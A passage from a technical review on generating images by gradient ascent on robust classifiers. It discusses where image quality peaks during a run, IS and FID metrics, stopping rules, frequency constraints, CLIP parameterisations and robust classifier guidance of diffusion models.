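They prove that, as the changes shrink, this ratio approaches the share of the gradient's squared length that points off the manifold. If $\rho$ is 0.01, the off-manifold part of the gradient is at most a tenth of its total length. Being robust to off-manifold changes is therefore equivalent to having gradients that point along the manifold.

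Robust training penalises sensitivity to all changes, both along the manifold and off it. But a classifier needs some sensitivity along the manifold to tell a cat from a dog, and it needs none off the manifold. Training can remove the off-manifold sensitivity without reducing accuracy, so it should remove that first. Srinivas and colleagues support this argument with experiments but do not claim to prove it.

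The ideal classifier's gradient is narrower still. If the background is independent of the class, it contributes the same term to every $\nabla_x \log p(x \mid j)$ and cancels in the formula given earlier, so the gradient covers only the parts of the image that separate the classes. Srinivas and colleagues suggest that these are the gradients people find meaningful.

To test the account, they trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several methods, including adversarial training and randomized smoothing, and increased the strength of each step by step. An autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, gave them a 128-dimensional estimate of the manifold around each photograph. They found three regimes:

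- With weak robustness, the networks were accurate but more sensitive to changes off the manifold than along it.
- With intermediate robustness, sensitivity off the manifold had fallen and sensitivity along it had hardly changed.
- With excessive robustness, sensitivity along the manifold fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply.

They then compared the networks' gradients with those of a diffusion model, an image generator that estimates how to change an image to make it more likely. The visual similarity rose with robustness, peaked in the intermediate regime and then declined. The same happened with adversarial training on ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. If a network no longer responds to the difference between a cat and a dog, its gradient is no use for turning one into the other. Kaur and colleagues found more coherent objects with stronger smoothing, but the decline in similarity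 suggests that this improvement would eventually stop.

These measurements concern single gradients at photographs, and following even a perfect gradient there leads off the manifold because the manifold is curved. Suppose the manifold is a sphere of radius 10, and each step has length 0.5 and is at right angles to the radius. The image is 10.7 from the centre after 60 steps and 15 after 500. Even if the ascent stayed on the manifold, the ideal gradient would lead to the dogs least like any other class rather than the most typical dogs.

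### Does more robustness cure the problem or delay it?

Mirza and colleagues come closest to comparing robust networks as image generators. They started from seeds built from the principal components of each class, then followed the gradient of the target's logit with momentum (each step carries over part of the previous one) and a little added noise. The table shows their results for networks trained with an $\ell_\infty$ limit. TRADES and MART are variants of adversarial training, and the last network was trained on millions of synthetic images as well as photographs.

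| Training | Robust accuracy | IS (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 49% | 7.96 | 72.2 |
| TRADES | 53% | 7.19 | 72.5 |
| MART | 56% | 8.11 | 67.0 |
| TRADES with synthetic images | 71% | 7.66 | 97.4 |

The most robust network has by far the worst FID. With a Euclidean limit the order reverses, and the network that learnt from synthetic images has an FID of 30.7, compared with 45.2 for standard adversarial training. The networks also differ in their training loss and data, so neither comparison isolates the effect of robustness. But the results show that more robust networks don't always make better pictures.

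Judging by the run lengths, adding synthetic images to the training seems to delay the distortion rather than prevent it. Mirza and colleagues used 20 steps for the standard adversarially trained network and 150 for the one also trained on synthetic images. When they used the second network's settings on the first, colours became too strong and class features were exaggerated. They warn that too many iterations can carry an image off the manifold. In their plot of a generation run, the target's energy fell until it matched the average for real images of the class, so the score in that run did not rise far above that of photographs.

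The step counts may exaggerate the delay. These were plain gradient steps, so a network with flatter logits moves the image less at each one. Momentum also differed. The longer run carried 80% of each step into the next and the shorter run 50%, so with the same constant gradient the longer run would push an image almost 19 times as far in total. Mirza and colleagues do not report how far the images actually moved, so the more robust network may tolerate more movement, or its images may simply have moved more slowly.

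The one-dimensional example suggests why adversarial training is likely to delay unreal images but unlikely to prevent them. Suppose an attacker can move each number by up to $\varepsilon$ towards the other class. Adversarial training then gives a linear classifier log-odds of $2(1-\varepsilon)x$ instead of $2x$. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the probability for the most typical dog, at $x = 1$, falls from 0.88 to 0.73, much as robust networks give real photographs lower probabilities. To reach a probability of 0.9, the ascent now has to go to $x = 2.2$ instead of 1.1, well past the typical dog. As $\varepsilon$ approaches 1, the slope approaches zero and the classifier can no longer tell the classes apart. For any smaller $\varepsilon$, the score rises more slowly but keeps rising with $x$, so $x = 10$ still scores higher than $x = 1$.

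## When does image quality peak?

An ascent from a blurred seed at first makes the image look more like a photograph, but can turn it into a caricature if it runs long enough. Quality should therefore peak partway through. When it peaks depends partly on how quality is measured, because an image can be easy to recognise without looking real, and images that each look real can vary much less as a set than photographs do.

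### Two measures, two winners

Santurkar and colleagues compared their generated images with those from BigGAN, the leading image generator at the time, and WGAN-GP, an older one. Both are generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to make images that a second network cannot tell from real ones.

| Images | IS on CIFAR-10 | IS on ImageNet | FID on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 11.2 | 331.9 | – |
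| BigGAN | 9.22 | 233.1 | 7.4 |
| WGAN-GP | 8.4 | 11.6 | – |
| Robust classifier | 7.5 | 259.0 | 36.0 |

On ImageNet the robust classifier beats BigGAN on IS but does much worse on FID. The formula for IS shows how this can happen. Its logarithm is a difference between two entropies:

$$\log \mathrm{IS} = H\big(p(y)\big) - \mathbb{E}_x\, H\big(p(y \mid x)\big)$$

The entropy $H$ is high when probabilities are spread evenly across classes and zero when one class has all the probability. The first term measures how evenly the whole set covers the classes, and the second measures how widely Inception spreads its probabilities for each image. If the set covers all 1,000 classes evenly, 1,000 divided by IS is the effective number of classes Inception spreads its probabilities over per image. This number is 3.0 for real photographs, 3.9 for the robust classifier's images and 4.3 for BigGAN's. The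 robust classifier therefore has a higher IS than BigGAN because Inception's probabilities are slightly more concentrated for its images.

Santurkar and colleagues give much the same explanation. They describe their samples as essentially adversarial examples. Such examples often transfer from one network to another, so the samples probably make Inception confident too. GANs instead learn to match real images, which should lower their FID.

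The CIFAR-10 results fit this explanation. The ImageNet classifier and Inception learnt the same 1,000 labels, so maximising the classifier's "Afghan hound" score means optimising for a class that Inception also has. The CIFAR-10 classifier learnt ten broad labels that don't match Inception's one to one, and its images have the lowest IS of the three generators.

The one-dimensional example with dogs and cats shows how IS and FID change during an ascent. Real dogs are spread around $+1$ and real cats around $-1$, each with standard deviation 1. Every cat moves a distance $t$ towards the dogs, and every dog moves the same distance towards the cats. IS uses the ideal classifier, and FID uses the number itself as its only feature.

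| Distance $t$ | Average log-odds of the target class | IS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 1.40 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.26 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.40 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.69 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 18 | 2.00 | 58 |

At $t = 2$ the former cats are distributed exactly like real dogs and the former dogs like real cats, so this is the true peak of image quality. FID is zero there and rises afterwards, while IS keeps rising towards its maximum of 2, the number of classes.

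In this example, IS exceeds its value for real data as soon as the images pass the peak, so an IS above that of real photographs suggests that an ascent has gone too far. The generated ImageNet images have an IS of 259.0, below the 331.9 for photographs, but they could still be past the peak, since other faults could have lowered Inception's confidence.

FID can be misleading too, because it is also zero at $t = 0$, where no cat has yet become a dog. It compares the whole set of images with real data and does not take the intended classes into account.

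### Ascent from real photographs

The same problem arises with real images. Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, used ascent to explain a classifier's decisions. They started from a photograph and searched within a limited distance of it for the image to which the classifier gave the highest probability of another class. They point out that a method that barely changes the photographs will get the best FID.

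They therefore measured FID on two sets of starting images. One was the ordinary ImageNet test set, with the second most likely class as the target. The other came from ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O, two collections of unusual pictures that need substantial changes to resemble ordinary ImageNet photographs. After inspecting the results themselves, they judged that the average of the two FID scores best reflected realism.

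Boreiko and colleagues wanted to find the best way to measure the distance. They compared three norms of the change $\delta$:

$$\lVert \delta \rVert_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}, \qquad p = 1,\ 1.5,\ 2$$

Suppose an ascent can either change one pixel value by 0.5 or change 100 values by 0.005 each. The concentrated change has size 0.5 in any $\ell_p$ norm, while the spread-out change has size 0.5 in the $\ell_1$ norm, 0.11 in the $\ell_{1.5}$ norm and only 0.05 in the Euclidean norm. A Euclidean budget therefore favours small changes all over the picture, while an $\ell_1$ budget allows large changes to the few values that raise the score most.

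The $\ell_1$ images had colour artefacts, with single pixels pushed to extreme and unnatural colours, and the Euclidean images had changes in the background. With $\ell_{1.5}$, most of the changes were on the object. The table gives FID for a robust ResNet-50 further trained against attacks in several norms.

| Norm and radius | Test photographs | Unusual images | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$, 400 | 9.6 | 35.7 | 22.6 |
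| $\ell_{1.5}$, 50 | 6.9 | 22.6 | 14.8 |
| $\ell_2$, 12 | 7.9 | 23.1 | 15.5 |

The advantage of $\ell_{1.5}$ over $\ell_2$ is small and depends on the network. Without the further training, $\ell_2$ had the better average, 15.6 against 16.4 for $\ell_{1.5}$. There is also no single way to match radii across norms, so the comparison partly reflects how far each radius let the images move.

Boreiko and colleagues also showed images for 94 targets to eighteen machine-learning researchers, none of whom worked on such explanations. The researchers marked which of the three versions had each of three properties, and could mark several versions or none.

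| Property | $\ell_1$ | $\ell_{1.5}$ | $\ell_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks realistic | 23.5% | 38.2% | 33.8% |
| Adds meaningful features of the target class | 37.5% | 63.1% | 64.0% |
| Changes are subtle but understandable | 34.7% | 49.1% | 41.5% |

Participants were much more likely to see meaningful features in an image than to call it realistic, even when the changes were fairly small. With the Euclidean norm, they saw features of the target class in 64% of answers but called the image realistic in only 34%.

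The difference in realism between $\ell_{1.5}$ and $\ell_2$ is statistically significant ($p = 0.02$). However, each participant rated many images and the test treats every answer as independent, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. There is also no comparable realism figure for unaltered photographs, so it is hard to tell how strict the participants were.

Every search was allowed 75 iterations and five restarts, so the study compares norms rather than run lengths. For $\ell_{1.5}$, Boreiko and colleagues also show the same photograph changed towards the same target at increasing radii, such as a fig becoming a strawberry or a pineapple. The changes are subtle at radius 50 and stronger at larger radii, but participants did not rate realism at each radius.

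Even the images that participants rated come from an early part of the path. No pixel value can change by more than 1, so the square of each change is at most its size raised to the power 1.5. An $\ell_{1.5}$ radius of 50 therefore allows a Euclidean distance of at most $\sqrt{50^{1.5}} \approx 19$. The corresponding limit for the $\ell_1$ images is 20, and the Euclidean radius was 12. Santurkar and colleagues allowed a Euclidean distance of 40 when they generated ImageNet images from scratch.

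### What people recognise as the budget grows

Two experiments measured human responses at several increasing Euclidean budgets. Both used full-size ImageNet pictures and robust ResNet-50s, but they tested recognition rather than realism.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed people altered photographs for 200 milliseconds each and asked them to choose one of nine kinds of animal. When the ascent only had to lead away from the original category, about 90% of answers at a budget of 30 named a different category. When the ascent targeted a specific category, people chose that category about 60% of the time at the same budget, compared with about 11% expected from guessing. Altering the photographs with a standard network's gradients hardly changed people's answers.

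A distance of 30 is an average change of 0.08 per pixel value. Gaziv and colleagues found that two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, and estimated that random changes of up to 30 do not affect human recognition. An ascent can therefore change what people see while moving the image much less than the distance to a typical photograph of another class.

The number and size of the steps rose with the budget, from 200 steps of size 0.02 at the smallest budget to 2,000 steps of size 2 at a budget of 50. If the steps had a fixed length, those 2,000 steps could cover a distance of 4,000, or 80 times the budget. The experiment therefore shows how recognition changes with distance when the ascent has ample time to rearrange the image at each budget, but not what the same 2,000 steps would do without a distance limit.

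Recognition is a poor substitute for realism, as results from different starting images show. People chose the target 60% of the time when the ascent started from ordinary photographs in the nine categories, and 70% of the time when it started from uniform noise. Yet Gaziv and colleagues note that images made from noise often failed to look convincing for some targets. Noise contains no other animal to compete with the target, so people may choose "dog" for an unconvincing image of a dog because it is the best of the nine available answers.

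*L-WISE* (Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues, 2024) used ascent to make photographs easier to recognise by raising the logit of the correct class, so that a picture of a frog became more frog-like. The 62 participants saw each image for only 17 milliseconds and chose among 16 kinds of animal. Their accuracy rose with the budget, from 75% on the original photographs to 84% at a budget of 20, the largest tested. The gains became smaller as the budget grew.

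With nearly 2,000 answers for each budget, the improvement is unlikely to be chance. General contrast enhancement probably doesn't explain it, because three standard tools for adjusting lighting and contrast had no significant effect on accuracy, even though their average changes to the images were larger, between 26 and 106. The classifier's logit also helped predict which unaltered photographs people would recognise, so among real photographs a higher score tends to mean a clearer example of the class.

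Neither experiment found a decline in recognition, which suggests that recognition peaks or levels off at a budget of 20 or more on these networks. Realism may peak earlier. An exaggerated frog can be easier to name at a glance than a real one, so accuracy on this task could keep rising even as the images become less realistic.

Variety may fall even sooner. Talbot and colleagues observed that raising the logit could make the images of a class more alike. In a separate experiment on skin lesions, where the ascent also lowered the logits of rival classes, large budgets turned pictures of benign moles into smooth, uniform blobs. Their smoothness distinguishes them from melanomas, which tend to have irregular borders, but the blobs lack much of the variety of real moles. A test that shows one image at a time would not detect this loss.

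### Energy models that look right after 100 steps

The contrast between short and long runs is clearer in energy-based models, which are networks trained to give low energy to real images and higher energy to others. People generate images from them with Langevin dynamics, the same noisy gradient steps that Zhu and colleagues used.

Nijkamp and colleagues studied these models in two 2019 papers. In *Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model*, they generated realistic faces from uniform noise in 100 steps. In *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models*, they let such runs continue. With every earlier implementation, the long runs ended in oversaturated images with much lower energy than real data. They wrote that this difference seemed to have gone unnoticed, probably because people had looked only at images from short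 runs.

Runs that started from real photographs of flowers also drifted to oversaturated images. These runs corrected for the errors that finite steps introduce, so the drift came from the energy function. It assigned the oversaturated images a higher probability than the photographs.

Each training update compares real images with the results of a short run, so training makes images look realistic at the point where such a run ends. The updates do not use images from longer runs, so quality can peak near the run length used in training.

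Robust classifiers have no such built-in peak. Adversarial training uses a short ascent, seven steps in Santurkar and colleagues' work, that makes only small changes to photographs. It never tests whether an image made from a blurred seed looks real after 60 steps. The results from energy-based models support the general point that realistic images after a short run are not evidence that the score is highest for realistic images, but they cannot be used to predict when a robust classifier's images will get worse.

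### Stopping rules

The simplest rule is to stop after a fixed number of steps, as Santurkar and colleagues did. Every seed then gets the same number of steps, even though some may already resemble the target class and others may need large changes.

Another rule is to stop when the classifier's probability for the target class reaches a threshold, such as the 0.9 that Salvatore and colleagues used. The stopping point then adapts to the seed, but it may come before people see the target class. Gaziv and colleagues compared people with a second robust network that had not guided the ascent, and found that people typically needed about twice as large a change to abandon the original category as often as the network did.

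A third approach uses the scores of real photographs to decide when to stop. Hussain and Briglia, in *Understanding Adversarial Training with Energy-based Models*, a follow-up to the work of Mirza and colleagues, developed a rule of this kind. They calculate the mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ of the energy $E(x,t)$ over all training images of the target class $t$, and stop each run as soon as

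$$E(x,t) < \mu_t - \sigma_t$$

Since the energy is the negative of the logit, the run stops when the target's logit is one standard deviation above the average for real images. If the logits of real images follow a normal distribution, about 16% of them are higher than this. The rule makes an image a somewhat stronger example of its class than the average real image, but keeps its score within the range of real images.

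This avoids extreme scores but cannot guarantee realism, because many unreal images also have a logit in the normal range. It can also reduce variety. In the one-dimensional example, the log-odds of real dogs have mean 2 and standard deviation 2, so the same rule would stop every run at log-odds of 4, the point $x = 2$, and all the generated dogs would be identical. Drawing each run's stopping score from the scores of real dogs would restore the spread in this example.

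Hussain and Briglia needed a flexible rule for the number of steps because they had changed how the seeds were built. Mirza and colleagues had built each seed from the principal components of a whole class, which gave smooth images but little variety. Most of the generated cars were red, for example. The newer method picks one training image, finds the most similar images in the same class, and builds the seed from the principal components of that group. These seeds have very different energies, so no single number of steps suits them all.

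The generated images became more varied but lost some fine detail. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10.

| Classifier | Seeds and stopping | IS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | Whole class, fixed steps | 8.58 | 45.2 |
| Standard adversarial training | Similar images, adaptive stopping | 8.39 | 57.5 |
| Trained with synthetic images as well | Whole class, fixed steps | 8.97 | 30.7 |
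| Trained with synthetic images as well | Similar images, adaptive stopping | 8.63 | 49.8 |

Both measures got worse with the new method. Hussain and Briglia attribute this to a trade-off between quality and variety. But they changed the seeds, the stopping rule and the objective together, so the table doesn't show whether adaptive stopping helped or hurt. The new objective also lowers the logit of the strongest rival class. A direct test would keep the seeds and objective the same and compare the adaptive rule with fixed run lengths.

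### What moves the peak

No published study appears to have plotted human ratings of realism against the number of steps when a robust classifier's score is maximised without a distance limit. But the available results show that no single number of steps could be right for every run.

The seed has a large effect on image quality. Mirza and colleagues generated images from three kinds of seed, using the same network trained with an $\ell_\infty$ limit. FID was 357 from random noise, 65 from a Gaussian fitted to each class, and 97 from principal components. The images from noise had saturated colours and no clear object shapes. A better seed needs fewer changes, so image quality should peak earlier. A run from noise may never produce a realistic image.

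The curve probably has a different shape when the seed is a photograph. The image starts out perfectly realistic but in the wrong class. It may then pass through blends of the two classes and become a fairly convincing member of the target class before the exaggeration sets in. Realism could therefore fall, rise and fall again. A study that measured only realism would find the highest value at step zero.

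Different measures also rank the seeds differently. Mirza and colleagues judged the images from principal components more realistic than those from class Gaussians, whose colours were too saturated. Yet with a network trained under a Euclidean limit, the Gaussian seeds had the better FID, 27.7 to 30.7. Principal components had the better Kernel Inception Distance, which also compares images with the features of real ones, 0.51 to 0.56. FID can thus fail to reflect a fault that people can see, and the point in a run where it is lowest may not be the one people would choose.

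The target class also matters. Boreiko and colleagues found that small budgets were enough for some images, while others needed larger ones because their colour or shape had to change a lot. Attempts to turn a paddle into a bearskin hat were among the worst-rated results in their study. These attempts failed within the budget set for each of the three norms, so the runs ended before image quality could peak.

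Results also vary between classifiers. Gaziv and colleagues compared networks trained with Euclidean budgets of 1, 3 and 10. The network trained at 3 needed the smallest changes to steer people towards a chosen category. The one trained at 10 was close behind, and the one trained at 1 was much less effective. Mirza and colleagues saw exaggerated colours when they ran an ordinary adversarially trained network with the settings for a 150-step run, which suggests that its image quality had peaked before the run ended.

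The number of steps is also a poor scale for comparing runs, because halving the length of every step roughly doubles the number needed to follow the same path. Distance from the seed is better, but it still depends on the seed. Comparing the target's logit with the logits of real photographs might be better still, because it shows how typical the image's score is for its class.

For ImageNet-sized pictures, the published measurements give only a rough range for the peak. People recognise the target class fairly often at a distance of 30, and Santurkar and colleagues considered their generated images realistic with a budget of 40. For a mid-grey seed, the peak is very likely below 194, the distance at which every pixel would be fully saturated.

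### An experiment that would locate it

Experimenters could start with one robust classifier, trained with a Euclidean limit, and raise each target's logit in fixed-length steps, with no limit on distance from the seed. For every seed, they would save the image after 0, 10, 20, 40 and 60 steps, then at wider intervals up to several thousand. Each time, they would record the distance from the seed, the target's logit, and the share of pixel values that had reached 0 or 1. They would repeat the runs from class Gaussians and from photographs, with the log-probability as the score, and on more and less robust networks.

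People would then do two tasks. The first would measure realism by showing them a generated image beside a real photograph of the same class and asking which is real. If they were right only half the time, the generated image would be indistinguishable from a photograph. The second would measure recognition by asking them to name the class after a brief view of a generated image. The experiment could then test whether recognition keeps improving after realism has started to fall. No participant should see the same seed at two run lengths, since the earlier image would influence the later judgement.

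Such a study is feasible. Suppose people mistake a generated image for the photograph 40% of the time at the best run length and 35% at another. Detecting this difference with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 1,500 independent answers for each run length. Twelve run lengths would need about 18,000 answers, almost exactly as many as Talbot and colleagues collected. Repeated answers from the same people would raise the number somewhat.

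Experimenters should look for a peak in each group of similar runs before averaging. If half the seeds were at their best after 40 steps and the other half after 200, the average curve could look nearly flat, and stopping at 100 steps might suit neither half. Also plotting the ratings against the logit would test the rule of Hussain and Briglia. If the peaks for different seeds and classes all occurred where the logit matched that of real photographs, experimenters could use the score to decide when to stop. If they occurred at widely different logits, a stopping rule would need a measure of realism that does not come from the classifier.

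## Which limits on the search keep images realistic?

Norm budgets and stopping rules limit how far an ascent goes. Experimenters can also restrict which images it can reach, or make it move faster in some directions than others, without changing the classifier. Most of these methods come from work on standard networks, where ascent alone produces noise. Robust classifiers produce less noise, so the question is whether the same methods also prevent exaggerated colour, spreading texture and repeated objects.

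### Better seeds and added noise

With a good seed, the ascent has to create less of the image, and Mirza and colleagues' comparison of seeds showed how much this can improve FID. But the experimenter needs real images of the class, so part of the realism comes from those images. The score also still has no peak, so a long run can still push the image past what a typical dog looks like.

Noise can make the results more varied, but it doesn't correct a score that rises in the wrong direction. In the one-dimensional example, if the score were the true log-density of dogs, plain ascent would take every run to exactly $x = 1$, while the noisy steps of Langevin dynamics would spread the runs out like real dogs. But if the score is the ideal classifier's log-odds, $2x$, then once the step sizes $\eta$ add up to 100, the runs have moved outwards by 100 on average, with a spread of only 10. Nijkamp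 and colleagues' long runs are consistent with this, because they included noise and still ended in oversaturated images.

Experimenters can instead add noise only while computing the gradient, without adding it to the image itself, as Kaur and colleagues did with randomized smoothing. Stronger noise gave them more coherent objects, but they also used a differently trained network when they increased the noise. Each extra noisy copy requires another pass through the network.

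### Smoothness penalties and random shifts

Researchers who used ascent to visualise standard networks often subtracted a penalty $R$ from the score:

$$\max_x \; s(x) - \lambda R(x)$$

The penalty $R$ is meant to be large for unrealistic images, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. Nobody has a formula for realism, so $R$ relies on a proxy, usually smoothness. Some methods penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, while others blur the image at every step. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) reviews these methods and points out that they also suppress real detail, including edges.

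A penalty on squared differences between neighbouring pixels can be much larger for a sharp edge than for faint grain. In a row of 224 pixels, a single edge from black (0) to white (1) gives a total of 1. Grain in which each pixel differs from the next by 0.01 gives only 0.02, so the penalty is about 45 times larger for the edge. Adding up the absolute differences without squaring them reverses the order, with 1 for the edge and 2.2 for the grain, but still penalises every edge.

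The experimenter can also randomly shift, rotate and rescale the picture slightly before computing each gradient, so a pattern that raises the score only in one exact position adds little to the average score.

The 2017 article *Feature Visualization* brought these methods together and argued that standard techniques could solve many of the optimisation problems that spoil such pictures. One technique describes an image as a sum of waves, from broad ones that span the picture to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. The ascent adjusts the waves, which are scaled so that the broad ones change faster. The technique changes the path of the ascent but doesn't exclude any image, so fine patterns can still build up.

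The 2017 recipe already needed at least a dozen kinds of transformation for networks such as VGG, and Fel and colleagues report that it fails on modern architectures however many are used. They used it to make ten images for each ImageNet class from a vision transformer, a newer type of image network. On average, these images had much more energy than photographs at high spatial frequencies, which correspond to fine detail.

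Robust classifiers produce less of this fine grain, so smoothness penalties have less to correct. The penalties would also do little about exaggerated colour, because a large patch of pure orange is smooth except at its border. Random shifts don't discourage extra copies of an object, and similar alterations may have encouraged the extra cats in Addepalli and colleagues' pictures.

### Fixing the frequency magnitudes

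Fel and colleagues replaced the penalty with a hard constraint. Each wave in an image has a magnitude $r$, which is its strength, and a phase $\varphi$, which determines where its crests fall. Their method, Magnitude Constrained Optimization (MACO), sets every magnitude to its average over ImageNet photographs and lets the ascent change only the phases:

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(r\,e^{i\varphi}\big)$$

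Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ is the inverse Fourier transform, which adds the waves to form an image. The choice is based on experiments in which people recognised objects mainly from the phases. MACO needs only two random alterations, cropping and added noise, and no penalty weight $\lambda$.

The constraint keeps fine waves as weak as they are in the average photograph, no matter how long the search runs. Before any final rescaling, it also fixes the total contrast, because the squared magnitudes determine the sum of the squared pixel values. This matters for robust classifiers because Salvatore and colleagues found that their high-scoring samples had more total power than photographs. But the ascent can still concentrate the contrast in a small, garish area. Natural magnitudes don't guarantee a natural image either, since randomly scrambling a photograph's phases removes its objects without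 changing any magnitudes.

Fel and colleagues report better results than earlier methods, both by eye and on three automatic scores, for large networks that had not been trained to be robust. Repeated patterns remain a problem, so the team averages the gradients over the run to find the areas that most influenced the network, then makes the rest of the picture transparent. This helps viewers see what the network responds to, but it only hides surplus parts, and the ascent still produces them.

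The constraint can also be too tight. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) applied it to ascents that started from photographs, keeping each photograph's own magnitudes. The pictures were slightly noisier and had lower contrast than those made by adjusting the waves freely, and the paper suggests that the method was over-constrained here, probably because turning one object into another often requires a different balance of broad and fine detail.

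### An image as a sum of layers

Fort and Whitaker got recognisable pictures from CLIP, which is not a robust classifier, by changing how the ascent represents the image. CLIP turns images and texts into lists of 512 numbers called embeddings. The score is the cosine of the angle between the image's embedding and that of a text such as "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland". The image is a sum of layers, from a single pixel to the full 224 × 224, each enlarged to full size:

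$$I = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \tanh\Big(\sum_{r} \mathrm{resize}_{224}(P_r)\Big)$$

$P_r$ is the layer with $r \times r$ pixels, and the ascent changes all the layers at once. The layers affect how quickly patterns develop but don't exclude any images, since the full-size layer alone could represent all of them. If brightening every pixel raises the score, the gradients of all 50,176 pixels add up in the single pixel of the 1 × 1 layer, so it changes quickly. In a fine checkerboard pattern, the gradients of neighbouring pixels have opposite signs and largely cancel in the coarser layers, so only the finest layers can build the pattern.

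The tanh function keeps pixel values between 0 and 1 and makes them change more slowly near either end. For the same gradient, a value of 0.99 changes about 25 times less than a mid-grey one. This slows the drift towards pure colours but doesn't prevent it.

Each run had 100 steps of plain gradient ascent with a step size of 0.2. At every step, Fort and Whitaker averaged the gradient over 32 copies of the image, each shifted by up to 56 pixels in each direction, with added noise of standard deviation 0.2. They made the image larger than necessary, at 336 × 336, and cropped it at the end so that shifts never ran past the border. They also averaged over three CLIP models trained on different data, which helped slightly, but one model was enough. A run took seconds on a single graphics processor.

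To show what each part contributes, they compared three pictures:

- Direct ascent on the pixels gave the usual adversarial patterns.
- Adding the shifts, the noise and the three models gave some structure but no coherent picture.
- Adding the layers as well gave a coherent, recognisable image.

They write that neither the layers nor the random alterations are enough alone. The comparison doesn't include a picture made with only the layers, so it doesn't show how much the alterations add to them.

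They also measured how the generated image's power is divided between broad and fine detail. Power fell to about a quarter with each doubling of frequency (roughly $1/f^2$), as it does in photographs. This confirms that the image isn't dominated by grain, but it is weak evidence of realism because a photograph with scrambled phases would pass the same test.

Fort and Whitaker also had to change the score. CLIP can match an image to several texts at once, each with a positive or negative weight. They added "multiple exposure" with a weight of −0.3 to prevent several images from being stacked on top of one another. They also gave "Optical Character Recognition" a negative weight, because the ascent otherwise tended to put the subject's name in the picture. For national flags, they added "cohesive single subject" with a weight of 0.6.

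### Is the search at fault?

Fort and Whitaker suggest that adversarial patterns may result from optimising without regard to the structure of natural images, rather than from a basic limitation of the model. Their three pictures partly support this. The layers contain no information about volcanoes or Cambridge in winter, so CLIP's gradients must have held usable information about these subjects, even though ordinary ascent produced noise.

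The model can still be flawed even when a better search produces realistic images. Fort and Whitaker explain that the images matching a given embedding include both interpretable pictures and noise-like patterns. CLIP's score doesn't separate the two, so the search has to. People chose the search's layers, shifts and noise with natural images in mind, and this hand-made prior is partly why the results look realistic.

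The negative prompts are further evidence that the search is not the only cause of unrealistic images. Written words and stacked images appeared because they raised the score. Unlike fine-grained noise, they can have natural frequencies and be easy for a person to see. Fort and Whitaker removed them by using negative prompts to change what the ascent maximised. They also found that some CLIP models made particularly bad generators for no obvious reason, even with the same search.

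The evidence is mostly visual, with no FID or panel of human judges, and the paper acknowledges that quality varies between runs and prompts. It also lacks a full theory of why the layers work. The layers favour broad structure but don't exclude fine patterns, so 100 steps may be too few for those patterns to build up. Running the same search on a robust classifier for 100, 1,000 and 10,000 steps would show whether the layers delay the decline in quality, prevent it, or make little difference.

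### Guiding a diffusion model

A prior learnt from photographs can exclude much more than grain. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing a little of it at each step. To guide it towards a class, one adds the gradient of a classifier's log-probability for that class, multiplied by a guidance strength $s$, at every step. The diffusion model provides an estimate of which images are likely at all, which a class probability does not include.

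In *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022), Kawar, Ganz and Elad used a robust classifier to guide a diffusion model. An existing one would not have worked because the classifier has to classify half-finished, noisy images, so they trained a new one on ImageNet pictures of 128 × 128 pixels. They added a random amount of noise to each picture, then attacked it with a budget of 0.5 and up to seven steps, stopping as soon as the classifier misclassified it. Without this early stop, the combination of heavy noise and a full attack could have overwhelmed the classifier early in training.

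The robust classifier was compared with a standard one, each at the best guidance strength available for it. Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the region of feature space that real images occupy. Recall is the share of real images that fall within the region that generated images occupy, so it measures variety.

| Guidance | Precision | Recall | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
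| None | 0.70 | 0.65 | 5.91 |
| Standard classifier | 0.78 | 0.59 | 2.97 |
| Robust classifier | 0.82 | 0.56 | 2.85 |

All three FIDs are far below the 36.0 that Santurkar and colleagues reported for ascent alone, although the image sizes differ. Most of the improvement comes from the diffusion model, which was already given the target class, and from using any classifier at all. The robust classifier adds little to FID, but people chose its images more often than the standard classifier's. Kawar and colleagues showed them 200 pairs of images, each pair made from the same starting noise, and asked which image was more realistic and better matched the class. Of 5,018 answers, 40.4% favoured the robust classifier, 32.4% favoured the standard one, and the rest had no preference. In a few cases, the standard classifier gave better lighting, colour saturation or focus.

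### Guidance turned up too far

The same problem returns in a milder form when $s$ is large. In the one-dimensional example, a generator that knows the class produces dogs centred on $x = 1$. Guidance multiplies their density by the classifier's probability raised to the power $s$:

$$p_s(x) \propto p(x \mid \text{dog})\; p(\text{dog} \mid x)^s$$

The peak moves to about 1.4 at $s = 4$ and 2.5 at $s = 100$, where its width is roughly three-quarters and half of the original, respectively. The generated dogs are therefore more extreme and more alike than typical dogs. There is still a peak because the generator's pull towards likely images grows with distance, whereas ascent on the classifier alone would continue outwards forever.

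Kawar and colleagues measured the loss of variety on ImageNet with the robust classifier.

| Guidance strength | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Recall | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.39 |

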